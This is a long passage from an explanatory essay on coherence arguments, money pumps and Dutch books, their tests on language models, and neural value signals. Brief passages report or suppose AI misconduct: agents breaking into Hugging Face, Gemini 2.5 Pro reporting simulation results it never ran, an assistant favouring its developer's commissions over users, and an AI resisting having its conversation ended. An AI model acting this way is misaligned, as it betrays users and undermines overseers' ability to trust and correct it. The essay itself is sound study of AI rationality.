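Philosophers also disagree about what an agent with incomplete preferences should do when facing a gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the deeds to the cottage and which the deeds to the flat. Someone then adds $100 to the left envelope. Both envelopes give the man an even chance of each home, so the left one looks better. But whichever way the coin landed, he would be comparing one home plus $100 with the other home, which he can't rank. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that he is rationally required to prefer the left envelope. The committee model gives the same answer, because every member who likes money would vote for the left envelope. An agent can therefore have incomplete preferences and still choose sensibly under uncertainty.

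### Any behaviour maximises something

AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, raises a different problem. Even if an AI had to be an as-if maximiser, this wouldn't tell us what it would do. Suppose we know what an agent would do after any possible history of the world. We can then define a utility function over histories, h, and actions, a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

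The standard example of how any behaviour can maximise some utility function is a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. It perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to each twitch it makes and 0 to anything else, because it scores 1 at every step and no other behaviour can score more. But it would not take over the world to protect its ability to twitch.

Shah argues that any attempt to derive danger from the axioms alone must be flawed. If AI would be dangerous in our world, it should also be dangerous in a world where it could predict everything with certainty. That world would have no lotteries, so the axioms would require little more than transitive preferences. It would be very strange if we could infer that an AI would kill everyone from the fact that it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

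Shah worries about goal-directed AI, roughly AI that pursues outcomes in the world. But he thinks the case for expecting it rests on intuitions and on facts about what people will build, not on a theorem. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with him but describes the issue as more complicated than he suggests.

One response is to count an agent as goal-directed only if its utility function is simple. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes comparing the lengths of two computer programs that predict the agent's behaviour, one by working out which action would best serve a goal and the other by just describing the behaviour. The robot isn't goal-directed, because a program that repeatedly prints "it twitches again" is shorter than one that models the universe and the consequences of every possible twitch.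 For a strong chess program, saying that it plays to win is probably much shorter than listing its move in every position. Shah had already considered a similar definition and argued against it.

Another response is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time, not on how it got there. The professor could then no longer count his trip round the contracts as something he wanted, because he ends up in the same post with $60 less. But this also rules out ordinary human goals, such as that of a climber who may care whether she reached the summit on foot or by helicopter. Shah adds that the restriction does little unless the states are very coarse. A complete description of the world would include the professor's memories of trading, and he might value those.

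### Grace's reply

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that any behaviour could maximise some utility function, but argues that coherence arguments can make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. An agent's actions can look coherent from outside while its preferences conflict, and that conflict gives the agent a reason to change.

She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle their disagreement.

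Grace also imagines an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could invent a utility function that rates this result highly. But if the assistant is really trying to get a good membership and save money, it has wasted money and has a reason to make its preferences more consistent.

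Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated. It will then want much the same things as before but waste less effort working against itself, so greater coherence should usually make an agent more goal-directed.

She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and it may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. Shah accepts that the argument holds for agents that care about fairly simple things, but says it assumes goal-directedness from the start.

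Yudkowsky has since argued that training supplies the missing assumption. In reinforcement learning, developers reward an AI for the results of its actions. An AI that wasted time going round in circles would score badly, so training would remove its preference for doing so, even though a utility function over histories could represent that preference. He mentioned a recent incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the sort of behaviour such training produces.

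Another commenter agreed that this is a good argument, but pointed out that it depends on how companies train AI. He imagined a class of teenagers playing at trading shares who don't care who ends up with the most pretend money, and just want the prices to show their favourite numbers, such as 666. They would pass up easy profits. Someone replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that more coherent traders would dominate the market. That seems right if at least one student wants the money, but otherwise the easy profits may go untaken.

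### Whether every loss is worth avoiding

Bales divides the original argument into three claims: that each axiom has a money pump to support it, that advanced AI will avoid being exploited, and that it is useful to know that an AI acts as if it were maximising expected utility. He rejects all three.

Unlike Thornley, Bales accepts that there are money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but he says nobody has found one for continuity. The closest case is a man who will pay a penny to avoid any risk of death, even one in a billion. This may be foolish, but each penny buys him a lower risk, so he doesn't suffer a sure loss.

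Bales accepts that the work that goes into making AI more capable will probably make it less exploitable too, but doubts that it will remove every weakness. Successful organisations can have preference cycles. Suppose the three directors of a company vote on where to build a factory:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Lyon | Milan | Ghent |
| Bob | Milan | Ghent | Lyon |
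| Carol | Ghent | Lyon | Milan |

Majority voting can produce cyclic preferences. For example, one majority of a board may prefer Lyon to Milan, another Milan to Ghent, and a third Ghent to Lyon. Yet many boards decide by majority vote, even though their companies face strong competition. Either these cycles rarely do harm, or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

Satisfying the axioms also protects an AI less than it might seem to. To pump an AI, a trader would have to know its preferences and have the right goods to offer. Someone could take advantage of even a coherent AI by lying to it, threatening it or using better information about the stock market. An AI might gain more by learning about finance than by removing its last preference cycle.

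An AI with circular preferences may even have a reason not to give its successor coherent ones. Suppose the professor appoints a deputy to trade on his behalf. If her preferences aren't circular, she must lack at least one of his. If she ranks the associate post first, the assistant post second and the full professorship last, she will pay to swap a full professorship for an associate post. The professor prefers the full professorship, so he would think she was spending his money to make him worse off.

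Bales rejects the third claim for much the same reason as Shah, since a utility function can be found for any behaviour. The model becomes informative only if we add assumptions about what an AI is likely to want. We might get these from studying how developers train current systems, or from an argument that AIs will tend to have simple goals. But knowing that much about an AI's goals may be more useful than the model.

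He still thinks the model is worth using alongside others, such as game theory. In his weaker version of the argument, development will push AI towards expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations it often meets and where being exploited would lose it a lot. An AI that trades with people every day might look like a maximiser in those trades but have cyclic preferences elsewhere that nobody ever finds.

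### What survives

The arguments still suggest that a capable AI probably won't keep paying to trade in a cycle once it can see what is happening. But it could stop by using a patch, and if its preferences are merely incomplete, the patch need not conflict with any of them. Resistance to money pumps is therefore weak evidence that an AI behaves as if it maximises utility. An AI has more reason to complete its preferences if it often has to trade without knowing what offers will follow.

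The axioms don't determine whether an AI cares about money, its own survival or the exact pattern of its twitches. If advanced AI pursues outcomes in the world, it will be because of how people train it, or because it started with such goals and became more consistent in pursuing them.

The arguments don't establish anything about internal design. John and David's contract can make their joint choices fit a single utility function, but they are still two people, each with his own tastes.

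## Sure losses in language models and attempts to remove them

The man with the cottage protected himself by remembering what he had given up. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally starts each conversation with no memory of the others. Researchers can therefore test whether its answers are consistent by asking about related events in separate conversations, or by presenting the same choice in different ways, and they often find that the answers conflict.

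### Treating forecasts as prices

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ask a model for the probabilities of several related events and treat each answer as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. They then calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee at those prices. By de Finetti's theorem, this profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

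Their questions are about share prices. They divide each day's return by the share's recent standard deviation to get a number, z, so that a z of 1 is a fairly large rise for that share. One set of answers included these three:

| Event | Stated probability | Trader's bet |
|---|---|---|
| z is between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| z is between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a ticket |
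| z is between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a ticket |

The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to its probability, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The trader pays (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611 and receives 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. If z falls between −1 and 1, he collects a third on one of the tickets he bought and owes a third on the one he sold. Otherwise, none of the tickets pays. Either way, he keeps about 0.011.

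For the general case, let p₁, …, pₙ be the model's probabilities for n events, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets that the trader buys on event i, with a negative number for a sale. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. The measure of incoherence is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the trader's gain in outcome j. The minimum is his gain in the worst outcome, and maximising over his bets makes that gain as large as possible. Without the limit on the total stake, he could increase any guaranteed profit indefinitely by repeatedly doubling his bets. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

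The answer also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. In the example, raising the first two by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 would make them coherent, and no smaller changes would. On this scale, the woman who gave rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each scores 0.1, because a bookmaker makes 20 cents from her on two $1 tickets.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 combinations of a share and a date in late 2025. The models saw the share's returns over the previous 60 trading days, but not its name. The researchers divided the next day's return into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, and asked about each event in a new conversation.

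All 15 models were incoherent, but to very different degrees. The average guaranteed profit was 0.002 against the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Someone would match GPT-OSS-120B's score by giving rain and no rain a probability of 0.502 each, and Mistral Small 3.2's by giving them about 0.7 each. Even 0.002 is about 40 times what rounding could produce.

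The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But their average squared error ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold. Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate, as the forecasts of rain in the Sahara showed.

The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B to test what increases or reduces incoherence. They added to each question a remark that should have made no difference, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of the remarks increased incoherence, in the worst cases about tenfold. The largest effects came from a remark that the person felt optimistic and from one in which the person began "I don't know much about forecasting" and guessed 70%. A coherent forecaster might treat someone's optimism as evidence that a share will rise, but would then adjust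 all the related probabilities together.

Incoherence fell when the prompt included a count of how often past returns had landed in each range, but rose when the prompt named the company or quoted a news headline about it. It also rose when the questions were more closely connected logically, such as those linking the returns of two shares, even when the number of questions stayed the same.

Nobody traded at these prices, so the profits measure inconsistency rather than money anyone lost. The experiments with remarks and headlines used only one model and one kind of question.

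### Why perfect prediction can leave a gap

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that a model which learned this task perfectly could still be open to a sure loss, so a model's incoherence need not come from imperfect learning.

Suppose two people write equally often about whether a certain bridge is the longest in the country. One always says it is, and writes 60% of the texts that ask a yes-or-no question. The other always says it isn't, and writes 60% of the texts written as true-or-false quizzes. A perfect predictor of these texts will give "yes" a probability of 0.6 after the question and "true" a probability of 0.4 in the quiz.

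The model puts two prices on the same claim about the bridge, depending on the format of the question. A trader can therefore sell it a $1 ticket on the claim for 60 cents in one format and buy one back for 40 cents in the other. The two tickets cancel out whether or not the claim is true, so the trader keeps 20 cents, or 10 cents per ticket traded. More training text or a larger model wouldn't close the gap, because training never compares the model's answers to the same question in two formats.

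In the collection of text, the format is evidence about who is writing, and therefore about what comes next, so one could argue that the model is being perfectly rational. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but points out that users of the finished model choose a format for their own convenience, and their choice isn't evidence about the bridge. They want consistent advice from a model that is good at imitating the texts. The theorem covers only prediction, and developers usually train a model further before they release it, which might make the gap smaller or larger.

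Dragonevskiy also measured the gap in four small models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Typical guaranteed profits were close to zero within a single format. Profits averaged 0.02 to 0.15 per unit staked, depending on the model, between a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The largest model was nearly consistent about capital cities but not about which of two mountains was higher. This pattern fits the theorem, but Dragonevskiy noticed it only after looking at the data, so he doesn't count it as a test.

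The low figures within a format may also make a model look better than it is. The 7-billion-parameter model expressed near certainty in almost all its answers, and a model that gives high probability to both versions of a reworded claim is consistent about it even if it has no information on the subject.

### The argument that language models must be exploitable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues for a stronger conclusion, that no language model can be safe from sure losses. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and picks its answer on that basis. In Goldstein's view, choosing the most likely answer to a question about preferences is a different task from choosing the best option and can't replace it.

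Suppose a model has to choose drinks. Its probabilities for the answers reflect four possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | 0.4 |
| Coffee, juice, tea | 0.2 |
| Juice, tea, coffee | 0.2 |
| Juice, coffee, tea | 0.2 |

Tea beats coffee in the first and third rankings, which have a total probability of 0.6. Coffee beats juice and juice beats tea, each also with a probability of 0.6. If the model always gives the most likely answer, it picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, although none of the rankings is circular. The directors who voted on a factory site had the same problem. Many chatbots instead draw their answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Their choices can form a cycle whenever two different rankings are possible.

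The same thing can happen with probabilities. In this example, a model is unsure which of three forecasts to give for a football match:

| Forecast | Win | Draw | Win or draw | Chance of giving this forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 40% | 70% | 0.4 |
| Second | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Third | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.3 |

The model's most likely answer is 30% for a win and 40% for a draw. For a win or a draw, it is 30%, because the second and third forecasts agree on that figure. At these prices, the model would pay $30 for a $100 ticket on a win and $40 for one on a draw, and would sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if either happens. It loses $40 however the match ends. A person with the same doubts would average the forecasts, which gives 21% for a win, 25% for a draw and a coherent 46% for one or the other.

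Goldstein discusses three ways to remove the sure losses. The first is to ask all the questions in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers. A good enough model that had answered 30% and 40% would almost certainly continue with 70%. This patch is much like resolute choice, since the model sticks to its earlier answers regardless of what it would have said in a new conversation. Goldstein suggests that the agent, if there is one, may then belong to the conversation rather than the underlying model, and that a different conversation could produce an agent with different preferences.

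Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with forecasting questions, such as whether an upcoming Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on a review site. They looked for three faults: giving different probabilities to the same event under two descriptions, giving an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, and giving probabilities that don't add up to 1. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, they could make a Dutch book in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and fault. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

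The second way to avoid sure losses is to look for the model's beliefs in its internal probabilities instead of its answers. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) read the model's degree of belief from the probabilities it gives to the next word. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, its degree of belief in the claim is roughly 0.4, even if it prints "no". These probabilities can be coherent when the answers aren't. Goldstein replies that beliefs are supposed to combine with desires to guide action, whereas these probabilities select an answer with no desire involved. A trader deals with the printed answers, which would still be exploitable.

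The last possibility is that the model's word probabilities take a form that prevents the problem. The model could become certain of a single forecast or a single ranking. Or, after answering "no" for a win and "no" for a draw, it could also answer "no" for "a win or a draw", even though its probabilities for the separate results imply "yes". Goldstein thinks training works against both, because many different people write varied text, and a model predicts it best by spreading its probabilities.

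This defence seems weaker for models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model could list the three football forecasts, work out the average and then be nearly certain to print 21%. Andrews and Sarkar's results also suggest that spread-out probabilities aren't the main cause of incoherence in every model. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of questions, so its responses barely varied, but its answers to different questions were still inconsistent with one another. Goldstein's argument shows how a language model can be exploitable without any flaw in its training, but not that every model has to be exploitable.

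### Testing models' choices

Forecasts are only part of the issue, since the axioms are about preferences. In 2025, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper used language models' incoherent probabilities to build Dutch books against them, and their circular rankings to build money pumps. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites this work as evidence that such faults are directly exploitable.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms on several families of small models:

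| Axiom | Test | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask the same question twice with the options swapped round | The choice changes, or the model can't decide |
| Transitivity | Ask about three options in pairs | The choices form a cycle |
| Continuity | Offer $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raise the chance of $30 in steps of five points | The model switches between them more than once |
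| Independence | Mix both options with the same third prize | The preference reverses |

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately, in every model family and at every size tested. In later tests with money, the reasoning models mostly chose whichever option paid more on average, without being told to. Attempts to make a model act frightened or angry lowered its scores only modestly.

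In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A high score therefore shows that the model can follow an instruction and do the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence about the model's own preferences. The completeness test mainly detects sensitivity to the order of the options, which could come from incomplete preferences or from not understanding the question. In a separate test with coloured balls, one model that seemed to have balanced preferences turned out to be mostly picking options by their position.

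It isn't always clear whether an answer expresses a preference. When the researchers offered one model a choice between $20 and $30, it went back and forth in its written reasoning over whether an AI can receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

Tak and colleagues also asked the models for buying and selling prices of ordinary goods, such as a mug. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, so they miss some good trades, but this doesn't expose them to a money pump. All the models did the opposite on average. Suppose a model would sell a mug for $8 and pay $10 for the same one. If it acted on both prices, a trader could buy the mug and sell it back for a $2 profit, as often as the model allowed.

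Models have done better on shopping problems like the one with coffee and tea. Economists score the choices with an index that shrinks every budget until the contradictions disappear. The household spent $14 each month when the other basket cost $13, so its score is 13/14, or about 0.93. A fully consistent shopper scores 1. Andrews reports that an older model, GPT-3.5, averaged over 0.997 in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues and did better than human participants in similar experiments. But those problems had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so they offered few chances to be inconsistent. In another study he cites, telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent.

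### Patches when the model answers

The simplest patch is to ask related questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero, to about the level rounding would cause. Asking about each event together with its opposite also reduced incoherence, but pairing largely unrelated events increased it. So the model seems able to apply the rules of probability when the prompt shows which answers must be consistent.

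This works only for questions that somebody has thought to ask together. If each day's return falls into one of four ranges, the returns over four days have 256 possible outcomes, which can be combined into far more events than anyone could list in a prompt. The method also gives no protection when two users ask about related events in separate conversations, and a trader could deal with the model in both.

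Averaging several answers to the same question is even easier, and it never raises the guaranteed profit above the average profit from the separate sets of answers. If a model sometimes prices a claim too high and sometimes too low, the errors partly cancel. But GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answer, so averaging up to five answers helped only modestly.

A third approach leaves the questions alone and corrects the answers afterwards. In 2025 Paleka and colleagues checked whether models' forecasts obeyed the rules for opposites, combinations and conditional probabilities. They found many violations, even in models that reasoned at length, and showed that someone could improve incoherent forecasts without knowing what will happen. The woman's forecasts for rain and no rain show how this works. Suppose we change both from 0.6 to 0.5, and score them by adding up the squared errors:

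| | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The total error falls whatever the weather, although one of the two forecasts gets worse. Moving any incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared differences, always reduces the total squared error.

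Correcting a model's probabilities to remove sure losses doesn't always increase the number of correct answers. Dragonevskiy applied a similar correction to a small model. For claims paired with their opposites, the share of correct answers rose from 53% to 61%. This makes sense if the model tends to agree with whatever it reads. If it gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and its opposite 0.6, the correction changes these to 0.65 and 0.35, so the model no longer rates both as likely. But for the same claim in two wordings, the share fell from 50% to 47%, because making the two answers agree sometimes moved a correct answer towards a wrong one.

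Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper also corrected the models' outputs after generation. Preference cycles are harder to correct than forecasts because the axioms don't determine which preference to reverse, as with the professor's three contracts.

Letting a model reason for longer is a more general remedy, because nobody has to list the related questions first. Besides Tak and colleagues' results on the axioms, there is good evidence from tasks where models must revise their beliefs. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, gave models the exact probability of each measurement for each family, and asked them to work out which family a sample belonged to as results came in. The models' updated probabilities were badly wrong without written reasoning, but the newer models were almost exactly right when they used it.

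In a harder version with no exact formula for the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and sometimes reported results from a simulation it hadn't run. Once it could run code, it came close to the correct probabilities.

Mistakes in updating can cause sure losses of their own, as they did for the football fan who expected to turn gloomy. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how large these can be for any system that makes predictions and updates them. Let D be the gap between the system's current probabilities and the average of the probabilities it expects to have after the next piece of evidence. If the trader can never take more than the system has, he can guarantee himself at most

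D/(1 + D)

of its starting wealth. For example, if a model gives a claim 0.6 today, but its own expectations imply an average of 0.5 tomorrow, then D is 0.1 and the trader can take about 9%.

The same researchers asked when this kind of incoherence affects decisions that involve no trader. They had various systems, none of them chatbots, choose which data to collect next. Two ways of scoring the options always agree for a coherent system, but they often picked different data for an incoherent one. The harm this did, however, depended mainly on how accurate the system's predictions were. The researchers therefore treat incoherence as a warning, not proof, that decisions are going wrong.

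### Changing the model by training

A developer can also try to change the model's probabilities or preferences themselves. When this works, it is a repair, because the model then gives consistent answers without anyone grouping the questions or correcting the results.

Andrews proposes to penalise a model during training whenever its answers break the conditions of a representation theorem. He describes three penalties:

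- For forecasts, the penalty is the guaranteed profit from the best Dutch book.
- For shopping decisions, it is the shortfall from a perfect score on the budget index, which would be about 7% for the household.
- For investments under uncertainty, the model divides a budget among tickets that pay out in different circumstances. The penalty measures how far its choices are from fitting a single set of probabilities and a single utility function.

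Computers can calculate all three from the model's answers to invented problems, so nobody needs to know the right answers or rate the responses. A penalty of zero means no other test of the same rules on the same answers could find a fault. A model with a zero penalty on the investment problems would be an as-if maximiser across those problems, but it might break the axioms on others.

Andrews doesn't report any training with these penalties, but he cites related results. Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that updates its probabilities correctly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and its forecasts also became harder to exploit, even without a reward for consistency. So training models to forecast better may also make them more coherent.

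Dragonevskiy trained models against a trader. In his main experiments, the trader bet on pairs of answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two answers in a pair were about either a claim and its opposite or the same claim in two formats. Training reduced the trader's guaranteed profit and also rewarded correct answers to factual questions.

In the first experiment, profits from opposites almost disappeared, but two of the four runs bought this consistency by giving up on the truth. There is an easy way to do that, since a model that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 can't be caught contradicting itself about opposites. Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty, for the squared error on claims whose truth he knew, and ran the experiment again. The figures for the trained models are averages over ten runs:

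| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a claim and its opposite | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from one claim in two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit from chains of comparisons | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Correct answers on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The model became much harder to exploit and lost no accuracy. When Dragonevskiy removed the trader and kept the second penalty, profits from opposites still fell to 0.118, but profits from changing the format didn't fall at all. The trader therefore caused the improvement between formats, but only part of the improvement on opposites.

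How far this generalises is less clear. All these tests used claims that the model hadn't seen in training, and the chains of comparisons ("if one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third") were also a new pattern. Training on facts alone had made the model worse at these chains, and training against the trader undid this. But in the first experiment, training against the trader made no clear difference to claims joined by "and", another pattern that the model hadn't trained on.

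When Dragonevskiy tested a second small model with a new phrase for "not", the guaranteed profit rose from practically zero, its level with the phrase used in training, to 0.005. This was still far below the 0.126 for a version trained without the trader. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the original settings, accuracy on the facts fell to about 51% in one of the four runs. Changing the settings seemed to prevent this in a handful of further runs. Nobody has yet shown that such training works on ordinary, unscripted conversation.

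Every training method also faces a computational limit. Checking whether a large set of logically connected claims is fully coherent is an NP-complete problem, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the set grows. Dragonevskiy's trader looks at only a few claims at a time, so it can't rule out a Dutch book that needs many more. His training also deals only with beliefs, so it wouldn't remove preference cycles.

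### Coherence and good aims

None of these remedies gives a model better goals. An assistant that books hotels might always prefer the one that pays its developer the highest commission. Its preferences would be complete and transitive, and might satisfy the other axioms too. No trader could use it as a money pump, and it would pass every consistency test, but it would serve its users badly. Andrews stresses that even if a model satisfies all the axioms, its probabilities and utility function "could be terrible", and that developers still need other ways to judge and train it. Dragonevskiy makes the same point about beliefs, noting that no logical bet can exploit someone who consistently believes the earth is flat.

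Removing inconsistencies from a model with bad aims could make matters worse, because the model would waste less effort working against itself. Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI, and that keeping conversations short would help by giving its preferences less time to settle. By the same reasoning, an AI whose preferences last for only one conversation might resist having that conversation ended, since it could have different preferences in the next.

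However, the money-pump defence looks fragile. Filbry and colleagues' models became much more consistent once they had access to their own earlier answers, so an AI that kept a record of its trades could probably protect itself in the same way. A developer who trained away the AI's sure losses would remove the weakness in advance.

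## Whether brains and AI systems contain a utility function

Training a model to stop making choices that guarantee a loss can make it act, like Robert, the hospital administrator, as if it were maximising utility. But researchers can't tell from its choices alone whether a utility function inside it produced them. They have to study how the model arrives at those choices.

### Three tests

A system with a built-in utility function should contain some quantity that passes these tests:

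- *Common scale.* The quantity ranks outcomes in the same way in every context. If a diner's number for soup changes when the other dish is steak instead of salad, the number describes the menu as much as the soup.
- *Separation.* The system represents the quantity separately from its beliefs. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may think rain is unlikely, or he may not mind getting wet. A single number for "take the umbrella" would mix the two.
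- *Control.* Changing the quantity changes the system's choices in the way the theory predicts. The needle on a speedometer tracks a car's speed, but bending the needle doesn't slow the car down.

An observer can test for a common scale just by watching choices. The other two tests usually require looking inside the system or interfering with it.

### A chess program

A traditional chess program has two main parts. The search finds the positions that could follow from each move, and the evaluation function scores each one. A very simple evaluation function counts 9 points for a queen, 3 for a knight or bishop and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total.

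Suppose the program can take a knight with its queen or take a pawn with its bishop. The search finds that the opponent would then capture the queen but couldn't capture the bishop. Taking the knight therefore scores 3 − 9 = −6 and taking the pawn scores 1, so the program takes the pawn. If a programmer lowers the value of a queen from 9 to 1, the search still finds that the opponent would capture the queen, but taking the knight now scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the program takes the knight and loses its queen.

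The program has a common scale because the same formula scores every position in every game, and changing the formula changes its moves as predicted. It is less clear whether the formula is separate from the program's forecasts, because counting pieces is also a rough way to forecast who will win.

The separation is cleaner in a program that estimates the chances of each result. Suppose it gives a win 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and must choose between a certain draw and an attack with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. The draw scores 0.5 and the attack 0.4, so the program takes the draw. If its owner needs a win to stay in a tournament and lowers the value of a draw to 0.2, the program attacks, even though its forecasts haven't changed. This program passes all three tests.

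### Value signals in the brain

Researchers can record from a brain's cells, although they can't read its code. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region behind the forehead and just above the eyes. According to Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006), they found a group of neurons there that assigns values to different goods on a common scale.

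In these experiments, monkeys chose between juices offered in different amounts. If a monkey is as likely to choose one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple, one drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. The firing of some neurons varied with value measured in this way.

A neuron might instead respond to some feature of the juice, such as its sweetness. McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) suggested that features of the rewards might explain the apparent value signals in several studies. In a published correction, they acknowledged that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had argued firmly against this. The best evidence against it was that the neurons' relative responses to two juices varied with the monkey's relative preference between them from session to session. It isn't obvious why the responses of a neuron that only detected sugar would vary in this way.

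Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) describes a follow-up study in which some neurons responded to a good in the same way whatever else was on offer. A diner's neurons of this kind would respond to steak identically whether the other dish was salmon or lobster. Choices based on such a signal would be transitive.

The signal does change, however, when the range of offers is wider. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) describes neurons that adjust to the range of values available. Suppose a neuron's firing rate rises by 20 spikes per second between the smallest and largest offers in any session, starting from zero drops. If the largest offer is four drops, each drop adds 5 spikes per second, but if the largest is eight, each adds only 2.5. Two drops therefore add 10 spikes per second in the first session and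 5 in the second.

If the brain simply compared the firing rates, offering larger amounts of grape juice would make each drop of grape look worse against apple. In the experiments, changing the range of amounts offered didn't shift the monkeys' preferences this way, so some later stage of the decision must correct for the range. The common scale, if there is one, is a property of the whole circuit and can't be read from one neuron's firing rate.

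*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) cites similar evidence from a study of people, in which activity in the same part of the brain tracked the rate at which participants exchanged money for a look at attractive faces. But the review's subtitle raises the possibility that there is "No Common Currency of Value", and other researchers also doubt that there is one.

### Choosing without values

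In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but they doubt that this is how it usually chooses. A value, in their sense, is a single number for each item on a scale that covers every kind of good. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need such numbers. She takes the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she has to get somewhere.

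People can also choose between gambles by rules of thumb. With one of these, the priority heuristic, a person compares gambles one feature at a time and stops at the first clear difference. They compare the worst outcomes first, then the probabilities of those outcomes, then the best outcomes. A difference is clear if it is at least a tenth of the largest prize for outcomes, or at least ten percentage points for probabilities.

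Someone using this rule would give Allais's answers. Option A's worst outcome is 100 million francs and option B's is nothing. The gap is more than a tenth of 500 million, so she takes A. In the second question, both options can pay nothing, and the chances of that, 89% and 90%, are too close to matter. So she compares the best outcomes and takes D for its 500 million. She never works out what any of the gambles is worth to her.

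Hayden and Niv point out that a neural signal can rise with value without representing it. The signal might reflect attention, a planned movement or the energy an animal puts into its response, all of which tend to increase when the reward is better. Letting value depend on recent events, such as which fruit a man has just looked at, doesn't help, because some assignment of values would then fit any choice.

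They propose instead that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose a monkey gets juice whenever it looks left after seeing a blue square. Each reward can strengthen the habit of looking left, even if the monkey's brain never stores a value for the juice.

### Interfering with the brain

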